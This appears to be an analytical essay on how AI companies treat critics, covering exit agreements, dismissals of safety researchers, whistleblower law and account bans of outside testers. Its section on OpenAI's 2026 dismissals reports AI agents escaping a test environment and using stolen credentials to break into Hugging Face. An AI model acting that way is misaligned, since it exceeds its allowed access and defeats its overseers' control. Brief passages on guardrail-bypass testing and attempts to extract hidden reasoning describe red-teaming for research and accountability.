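There is a good case that OpenAI's exit agreements were not retaliation. Retaliation is a response to criticism, and OpenAI sent the agreements to departing employees who had not criticized it. Its representative wrote to one of them that the rule was "true for everyone", so an admirer of the company would have received the same release as a critic. And if OpenAI never canceled any equity units, those who refused to sign kept both their equity and their freedom to speak. On this view, the agreements were an attempt to deter criticism, which may be just as objectionable as retaliation.

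The opposing argument is that the people who signed immediately gave up the right to criticize OpenAI to keep pay they had already earned. OpenAI imposed that loss because of criticism, even though the criticism had not happened yet. It would be strange to call a company retaliatory for punishing one critic but not for binding 500 potential ones. Equal treatment is also a weaker defense when a rule burdens only people who might want to criticize the company.

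Both arguments are partly right, but it is better to distinguish retaliation from deterrence and call the standard agreements deterrence. If retaliation included every attempt to prevent future criticism, it would also cover ordinary settlements in which both sides are well paid for their silence. OpenAI's treatment of the man who declined the first set of papers is closer to retaliation, because the company made a new threat against one person in response to something he had done. But he had refused to sign a contract, and nothing in Vox's account suggests that he had publicly criticized the company. Kokotajlo's case is similar. He believed he was giving up a great deal to keep his right to speak, but the rule that seemed to require this was the same for everyone.

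Counting punishments misses the threats that worked, because a company has no one to punish when people stay silent. The confidentiality clause in OpenAI's agreements hid the threat as well. A company that would never have canceled anyone's units would therefore have the same record as one whose threat frightened everyone into signing.

Only the treatment of people who refused to sign can help distinguish these two companies, and few people refused. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 98 sign, and two refuse. If the company then says it has never canceled anyone's equity, its record depends on how it treated those two. A company that canceled equity in half of such cases would have a one in four chance of sparing both. After May 17, 2024, OpenAI's restraint became even weaker evidence, because canceling Kokotajlo's units would have been a public relations disaster.

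How much criticism the agreements prevented is uncertain. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who was bound by one until the release, argued that enforcing it would have looked so bad for the company that its main effect was on how constrained people felt. He thought some may have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause. He also explained the quiet that followed the release by saying that most people do not want to disparage a former employer or be part of a public controversy.

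Barnes, who signed the agreement, wrote that she could not recall the risk of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not apply to reasonable or factual criticism, and had sold her equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. She also said that she and many other researchers had felt able to criticize the companies honestly only among a few people they trusted. But she attributed this mostly to other causes, including a wish to be seen as neutral experts, ordinary confidentiality agreements, and the companies' informal power. By informal power she meant anything from a company "being a bit less excited to collaborate on research" to its firing a critic's colleagues.

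Some criticism followed after May 2024, including the open letter that June, but less than one would expect if the ban had been holding back a great deal. The letter's eleven signers from OpenAI are few compared with 500, and the scandal itself may have prompted the letter. The agreements probably silenced a minority of the people who signed them, though that minority may well have included those with the most to say, since the ban made no difference to people with no complaint.

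### The complaint to the SEC

In the summer of 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements with employees to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Their July 1 letter to its chair, Gary Gensler, was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators.

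The complaint covered OpenAI's employment and nondisclosure agreements as well as its exit papers. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) described a seven-page letter alleging that workers could have faced penalties under these agreements for raising concerns with federal regulators. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reported allegations that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and required them to get its consent before giving information to the authorities. A consent rule would be especially effective at stopping reports, because employees would have to alert the company before alerting the government.

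The whistleblowers also sent their letter to the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures".

Under the SEC's rules, a contract that discourages people from reporting to a regulator can itself be a violation, without proof that the company punished anyone. But the rules protect only what people tell regulators. For a former employee who wanted to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was neglecting safety, the May 2024 release from non-disparagement obligations did more than a successful SEC complaint would have.

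### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to promise not to criticize it and to keep the promise secret. This came out in the summer of 2024, when Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, publicly responded to an online allegation. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1, a little over a week after OpenAI's memo.

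McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". The difference matters because severance is extra money that a company offers when it dismisses or lays off an employee, so people who refuse the terms give up something they had not yet earned. If the engineer in the example had been offered $50,000 in severance, she would have lost that sum by refusing to sign, but kept her $2 million in equity. Many companies' standard severance letters contain a ban on disparagement and a confidentiality clause, and Anthropic may have used a lawyer's template.

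The secrecy of the agreements was harder to defend. McCandlish first said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. McCandlish then wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. McCandlish's first statement had been misleading, though the former employee thought it quite possible that McCandlish had not known about the mid-2022 agreement.

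Anthropic's release was also limited. McCandlish promised not to enforce the old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, but did not make clear whether they could criticize the company on other subjects, such as its treatment of staff. Anthropic would also continue to honor mutual agreements. It later released the man who had left in 2022 from his entire agreement, and he wrote that he did not think the company had behaved that badly.

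Anthropic was also late to disclose its non-disparagement clauses. It began changing its contracts while OpenAI was in the news for a similar clause, but did not say so publicly until someone accused it of using them.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

Similar terms survived elsewhere in the industry. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that employees at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had contracts that banned them for life from criticizing the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had accepted the ban as a condition of being hired.

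Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left in October over Google's growing involvement in military AI. She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. Her departure led colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the ban to former employees. Google had also recently stopped extending the ban past the end of employment in new contracts, but The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* noted that Google had not changed the old ones.

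The dispute is a clearer example of an unexecuted threat than OpenAI's, because Google says outright that it will not use the clause. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". A lawyer may instead have put it into a standard contract years ago and nobody thought about it again, but that is a poor reason to keep it in existing contracts now that staff have asked Google to remove it. An executive's assurance is also easier to withdraw than a signed amendment. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but an employee would need legal advice to know whether a particular criticism qualified.

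| Company | When people agreed to the ban | What they risked by refusing | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On leaving | Vested equity, or the ability to sell it | Removed from standard exit papers in May 2024, with most former staff released; mutual agreements remain |
| Anthropic | On leaving with severance, or on joining in some countries outside the US | Severance pay, or the job | Removal from standard agreements began in June 2024; no enforcement against safety concerns |
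| Google DeepMind, UK | On joining | The job | New contracts no longer extend the ban past employment; older contracts still do |

DeepMind's contracts can also restrict departing employees through notice periods and through noncompetes, which forbid them to work for a competitor for a certain time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who is now a vice president at Microsoft, wrote that employees contacted him every week "in despair" about these terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. The terms have an ordinary business purpose and apply whether or not someone is critical of the company, but they make it harder to resign in protest because the person may have to wait before taking a similar job.

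Some people leaving OpenAI and Anthropic now criticize them openly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers quit both companies within about a week in February 2026 and publicly warned of the risks. This is consistent with the companies having dropped their bans on criticism, but a few outspoken people don't show that everyone else feels free to talk.

Former employees are still bound by confidentiality agreements. Barnes considered these a bigger obstacle than non-disparagement clauses because they forbid any criticism that relies on what someone saw inside the company. For example, a former employee can now call OpenAI reckless, but may not be able to describe the meeting that convinced them of it.

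## Dismissing critics inside the company

A company can cite ordinary reasons for dismissing a critic, such as a breach of confidentiality or poor performance. Employees who warn outsiders about a danger often reveal something the company considers private, so the warning itself can break confidentiality rules. When the stated reason is poor performance, the company holds nearly all the evidence. In most of the cases that follow, both sides agree that the employee criticized the company and then lost the job, but they disagree about whether the criticism led to the dismissal.

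### Disputes over research papers

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and outside academics wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from internet text. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper. She also emailed an internal group to criticize how Google treated women and minorities. In December a manager told her that Google accepted her resignation and was ending her employment immediately.

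Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was typical, Google held Gebru to a standard that it did not apply to colleagues with less awkward findings.

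The manager's message is better evidence of motive than the argument over the paper. In it, the manager cited Gebru's email to the group as a reason for ending her employment immediately, calling parts of it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru had offered to leave under certain conditions, so she might have left anyway. But Google chose the date, and by its own account did so partly because of an email criticizing the company. Dean objected that she had urged colleagues to stop their work on diversity programs, which a company might not accept from any manager. Even so, this is one of the stronger cases for retaliation, at least in how abruptly Google ended her job.

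Helen Toner's case concerned her seat on OpenAI's board. In October 2023, while a director, she and two coauthors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The paper credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot and criticized how OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner that the paper could harm the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. He wrote to colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

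Altman then approached other directors about replacing Toner. According to the New Yorker, some of them compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented their colleagues as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out.

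Altman's motive is clearer than in almost any other case because he objected to the paper in writing. Trying to remove Toner for the paper was attempted retaliation, whether or not he misled anyone. He had a fair point that directors owe loyalty to the organization they govern, and many companies would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor at their expense. But Toner's duty was to a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and supervising Altman was part of her job.

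The attempt failed, and Toner lost her seat for a different reason. The board fired Altman in November 2023, and she left as part of the deal that brought him back. Any chief executive returning that way would have wanted the directors who fired him gone, whether or not they had published a paper. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that his worries about OpenAI's culture grew after three directors focused on safety lost their seats. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

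### Leaks and security memos

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, about two months after Gebru left. Mitchell had publicly criticized Gebru's treatment, and Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of it. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. If she did copy such files, many employers would have dismissed her. But she was looking for evidence against Google, so its managers could have been angry about the purpose of her search as well as the copying. To show that it dismissed her for the copying, Google would have to show how it treated employees who copied similar files for harmless purposes.

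OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo reported that the company had also fired Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety, but that it was unclear what the two had leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed effort to remove Altman. OpenAI's leaders could therefore have distrusted Aschenbrenner because of that alliance rather than anything he had said about safety.

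Aschenbrenner gave his own account two months later. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. *OpenAI #8*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying he received "an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board". He said that before his dismissal, OpenAI questioned him about his views on security and about the superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

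By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that sharing such drafts for feedback was normal at OpenAI. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him instead of giving him a warning because of the security memo.

If OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner rather than warning him because of his memo, it retaliated, even though the leak might have justified a warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". Mowshowitz had found Aschenbrenner's account convincing in June, partly because he had seen no denial, but that reason no longer holds. A record of the dismissal meeting would settle the matter, if OpenAI kept one.

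### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after a serious security failure. In July 2026 a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, that Balesni also worked on it, and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

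All three had also spoken publicly about AI safety, posting regularly in the weeks before OpenAI dismissed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarizes CNBC's reporting that their September posts either called for the leading companies to slow down or raised safety concerns.

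OpenAI first explained the dismissals publicly on October 1, saying the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying the allegation, and each gave a separate account online.

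| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, but not in writing, that it objected to how he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting; she asked IT to end it, opened one sensitive email by mistake, and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | No specific reason made public | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

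The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site. On September 1, the site had published concerns that the design of OpenAI's newest model made it harder to monitor. Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. He wrote that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

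OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers disclosed. It denied that the dismissals were related to speaking out and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. But it did not answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had broken. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also found no more specific reason in the company's statement.

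More details came out later in October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Many people set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. An employee leaking model designs would have good reason to use this setting, but so would one who wanted a private conversation. The setting would also have deleted any messages that could have cleared the three researchers.

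OpenAI had reason to worry about secrets at the time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the dismissals came after police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The company might therefore have punished carelessness harshly, no matter who was responsible. The timing fits this explanation about as well as it fits retaliation. An investigation that began after the September 1 article could easily have taken a month, and the researchers were posting about safety during that same month.

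Wang's account is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's. Dismissal would be a severe penalty for opening one email by mistake and reporting it immediately, so either OpenAI overreacted, it had another motive, or her account leaves something out. OpenAI says there was more to the case but has not said what. Korbak's case depends on what he told METR. If he gave its staff information that OpenAI had refused to share, the company could have dismissed any employee for that, critic or not. If he was only franker about how the incident happened than his managers liked, OpenAI dismissed him for being candid.

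There is too little public evidence to call these dismissals retaliation, mostly because OpenAI has withheld the facts that would settle the question. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar sent the company a letter requesting several of those facts. Constantin reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until November 13 to reply.

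The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, since METR was one of the four groups in the assessment program it announced in November. The program limits unapproved conversations with employees, which is consistent with the restriction the researchers feared, but OpenAI could also have set those limits because it sincerely believed its staff had told outsiders too much.

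### Dismissals over conduct, and a lawsuit against xAI

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy at OpenAI, opposed plans for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

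A discrimination complaint can come from someone with no interest in the policy dispute, which would make it a stronger defense than a vague breach of trust. Managers can also use a complaint as an excuse to remove someone they already wanted gone. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and what OpenAI did about similar complaints against executives who supported adult mode. None of this is public, so the case should hardly change anyone's view of how OpenAI treats critics.

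At Microsoft, the dispute is about how employees protested. In April 2025 an engineer, Ibtihal Aboussad, interrupted a speech by the company's AI chief to accuse it of supplying AI to the Israeli military. Microsoft fired her, writing that she could have raised her concerns privately with her manager. Like the aircraft maker in *McDonnell Douglas*, Microsoft could say it was punishing a disruption rather than an opinion. A fair comparison would be an employee who interrupted the same event over a parking policy. Microsoft would probably have disciplined that person too, but might not have fired them.

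In June 2026, Devin Kim filed a lawsuit in California over his firing from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leadership position. He alleges that he repeatedly complained about the lack of safeguards on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and an xAI cofounder, rejected his proposals even though Musk expected proper safety testing. He says Ba fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

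xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment, so only Kim's side of the story is in the report. His timing argument is good if Ba knew what the presentation would contain. But senior engineers also lose their jobs because they get on badly with a supervisor, and repeated arguments about safety could have been either the cause of a bad relationship or one symptom of it. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which shows that the dismissal did not end his career in the field. His lawsuit could give outsiders something they lack in the OpenAI cases. If it reaches discovery, his lawyers can demand the messages in which Ba explained the decision to others.

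### Joshua Achiam's protest

When Joshua Achiam criticized OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025, he thought he might be risking his career. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded his mission alignment team after 16 months and gave him the title of "chief futurist", according to The Next Web.

There is no evidence that OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team because he protested the subpoenas, though losing a team can be a demotion. OpenAI had already broken up two other safety teams after their leaders left, superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness that October. Given how often it reorganizes its safety staff, it might well have disbanded Achiam's team even if he had never mentioned the subpoenas. He also kept a job at OpenAI, with a title that sounds senior.

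His case is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI does not dismiss everyone who criticizes it in public. He accused the company of possibly abusing its power, in front of a large audience, during a damaging news story. But he needed no confidential information, because the recipients had already described the subpoenas. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers had all shared material or talked with outsiders about their work, and OpenAI cited the handling of information in each dismissal. OpenAI may tolerate opinions much better than disclosures. Even if it applies that rule evenly, the rule affects safety staff most, because their most useful criticism depends on what they have seen at work.

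### Who is protected in late 2026

The law gives little protection to employees who take their concerns to outside experts. Shortly after the October dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside safety group.

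SB 53, the California law that Encode supported, added protections in January 2026 for employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

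SB 53 divides the burden of proof much as Sarbanes-Oxley does, so an employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report, and to whom | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected lawbreaking, to the government or internally | Legal but dangerous conduct |
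| SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53, to the government or internally | Contractors, most other staff, and smaller harms |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected lawbreaking or a substantial and specific public danger, to a supervisor or public body | The press and outside experts |
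| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026; publicly only in some circumstances | Dangers that break no EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI-related violations and serious public dangers, to the government or internally | The press and outside experts, even if it passes |
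| Company policies | Mainly staff | Whatever the company decides to allow | The company judges its own conduct |

The European rules are the most generous in protecting people who go public. They cover someone who has reported internally and to the authorities without result, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Once the person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason. However, most of the people in these disputes worked in California.

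Several of them would have trouble using the American laws. Toner was a director, not an employee. Beiermeister's objection to sexual content did not concern a catastrophic risk. Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he must rely on older California law. That may explain why he alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, rather than just calling it dangerous. Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify, although anything he reported to his own managers might.

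Two OpenAI employees, who have not been publicly identified, come closest to what SB 53 protects because they reported a safety concern internally. According to the House letter, which cites The New York Times, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. But if OpenAI dismissed them for the warning, they would still have to show that they had reason to fear harm on the scale the law requires, or that the company was breaking SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

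Company policies could cover more than the law does. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation for raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in 2024 to protect staff who report violations of its safety policy. The staff who signed that year's open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked for something broader, an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators, and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

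Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. There is a good argument for his view. If the law protected them, an employee could give trade secrets to a friend at any nonprofit and call it whistleblowing. But the letter's proposal would avoid most of that problem if each company named the organization in advance and the organization agreed to keep its secrets. METR already works with OpenAI on terms like these. An employee who went to METR with a concern would still need OpenAI's permission to say anything confidential.

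## Suspending researchers' accounts

To find out whether an AI model will give dangerous advice, an outside researcher has to try to get it to do so. Terms of service usually forbid this because a criminal might enter the same prompts. So when a company closes a critic's account, it can often cite a real violation, and possibly dozens.

### Why testing breaks the rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its section on hacking allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but outside researchers don't own Claude, so they have to ask Anthropic for permission. In their safe harbor paper of March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the startup Inflection and the image generator Midjourney prohibited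 many of the tests that outsiders had already used to find flaws in AI models.

Researchers can avoid suspension by testing a model they can download, because running it on a university computer doesn't require an account with the developer. Meta made Llama 2 available for download, and the paper gives this as one reason so much early testing used Meta's models. But many of the most widely used models run only on their developers' servers.

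Some rules are also vague enough to worry researchers who test models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a rule on "sustained and needless" abusive behavior toward its models, which took effect on November 12. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reported that the rule still allows frustration, criticism and testing. A researcher who insults Claude for an hour to see whether it becomes hostile should therefore be safe, but Anthropic decides whether the insults were needless.

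### From flag to appeal

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, too many for staff to have read each user's conversations, so software must have made most of the decisions.

Anthropic's software may begin by blocking a single answer, which under the company's policy does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. If the company suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow or limit the account, suspend it, or close it permanently. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records stricter wording from the spring, when Anthropic said it might act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. Requiring only suspicion lowers the threshold on paper, although the new wording may only describe what automated detection was already doing.

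Users may lose their accounts without warning. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* compares several of Anthropic's documents and finds that the company promises a warning in only one, in a passage about illegal content and abuse reports.

Banned Anthropic users can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form, as Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains. OpenAI emails warnings and asks users to appeal through a link in the message, according to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account*. Anyone who has lost access without receiving an email has to try the help chat.

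An automatic ban cannot be retaliation if nobody involved knew about the criticism. But an appeal may be the first time that a person at the company looks at the account and learns whose it is. If the reviewer upholds a mistaken ban because the user is a critic, the company has retaliated, even though software imposed the ban for an unrelated reason. A researcher may therefore need to ask why the appeal was denied as well as why the account was closed.

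### Midjourney's bans

Reid Southen is a visual artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*. In late 2023 he found that a test version of Midjourney would produce near copies of film frames and famous characters from short, ordinary prompts. After he reported his first results, Midjourney banned him without a refund. Marcus wrote in *An artist fights back* that the company "retaliated" the same day by revoking Southen's access and wiping his history.

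Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, then worked with Southen on further experiments. Southen opened more accounts to finish them, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Marcus and Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2024) that the company also appears to have changed its terms just before Christmas. The new terms threatened legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service to try to violate copyright.

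Midjourney gave Southen no reason for banning him, though it could have argued that he was generating infringing images, that it noticed them because he posted them, and that it would have banned anyone it caught doing the same. The ban made it harder for him to publish more of these images, but it did very little to protect copyright, because everyone else could still make them. Marcus and Southen wrote that other users had widely reproduced the results within two days, and that a company could easily filter out requests for a character such as Batman.

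The first ban was therefore probably retaliation, though the evidence comes almost entirely from the two people who were in dispute with the company. The later bans are weaker evidence of retaliation. Many companies, including Anthropic, forbid banned users to return under another account, and Midjourney could have been enforcing its first decision without thinking about the research again. A record of Midjourney banning ordinary fans at the time for generating images of the same characters would change this judgment.

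Two other people lost their Midjourney accounts after using the tool to make a point about AI. Justin T. Brown, a video editor and satirist, spent a little over an hour generating realistic pictures of American politicians cheating on their spouses. PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023) reported that he meant them as a warning. To show the danger, he had to create the material he was warning about. A company that didn't want its tool used for political fakes would have had good reason to ban him even if he had meant the pictures as a joke.

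Tim Boucher, who used Midjourney for books and art projects, publicized its ability to generate nude images. Midjourney banned him, and he asked for a refund, his images and an explanation. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned from Platform* reported that he had received no reply. Midjourney did not answer the outlet's questions either. Boucher wrote that The Debrief's earlier reporting "presumably" caused the ban. The Daily Dot, a news site, later opened its own account to check his findings, and several innocuous prompts passed the company's filters. It is unclear whether Midjourney closed that account too.

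### OpenAI's warnings and a brief suspension at Anthropic

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry", and hid most of the model's written reasoning from users. When some users tried to get the model to reveal it, OpenAI warned them that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*.

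It is unclear whether OpenAI carried out the threat in these warnings against anyone. The warnings seem to have depended on what users asked the model, not on what they had said about the company. OpenAI had a business reason to stop everyone from asking for the hidden text, since competitors could learn from it. Safety researchers want to read that text because it can show why a model did something harmful, so the rule burdened them more than most customers, though it did not single them out. The warnings were therefore an adverse act with a plausible business motive.

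No case as well documented as Southen's appears to have come to light in 2025 or 2026. In the closest one, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger in April 2026. Steinberger created OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for AI agents, and was not testing a model's safety. He posted a photo of the company's message, which cited "suspicious" activity. His account was working again a few hours later, after the post had spread widely, according to *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026).

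Steinberger had recently criticized Anthropic for making OpenClaw users pay separately instead of through their Claude subscriptions. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026) reported that he found the timing suspicious, because Anthropic had just added similar features to one of its own products. He also worked for OpenAI by then, which gave Anthropic a second possible motive.

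Still, the suspension was most likely a false alarm. An automated filter can easily flag software that runs Claude through an agent framework, and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help. A company trying to silence Steinberger would have gained very little from locking him out for one morning. His audience may have helped him regain access sooner, though, and most researchers do not have one.

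### Suspended without criticizing anyone

In April 2025, the blogger behind Strange Loop Canon lost access to OpenAI's models. His questions first went to a weaker model, then stopped working altogether, and his saved conversations disappeared. His post *Deplatforming AI edition* describes his queries as mostly product documents and casual programming. He asked people he knew at OpenAI what had happened, but they did not know. If he had published an attack on the company the day before, losing access would have looked like punishment.

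Ordinary users describe similar suspensions on OpenAI's developer forum. *False Positive Account Deactivation* describes a user who received no appeal link and was waiting for a reply while the ban held up his work. *Help! Banned (API + everything)* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged its error but that the account was still locked. Neither story is independently confirmed, but both resemble researchers' reports closely enough to show that silence and a missing explanation are poor evidence of hostility.

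Google suspended an app developer, Mark Russo, after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive. He did not know that it contained child sexual abuse material. His report to a child safety organization eventually led to the dataset's removal, but he still could not access his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Google had a strong reason to suspend anyone who stored such files, and there is no sign that Russo had criticized the company. But his case shows that automatic enforcement can lock out someone who acted responsibly, and that reversing the suspension can take a long time.

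Anthropic's figures give some idea of how common mistaken bans are. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 bans and the company overturned 42,000 of them, or about 11 percent. In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts and granted 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, about 3 percent. The higher rate could mean that its filters had become less accurate or that its reviewers had become more willing to admit mistakes. Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day in the first half of 2026, and hardly any of those users can have been known critics.

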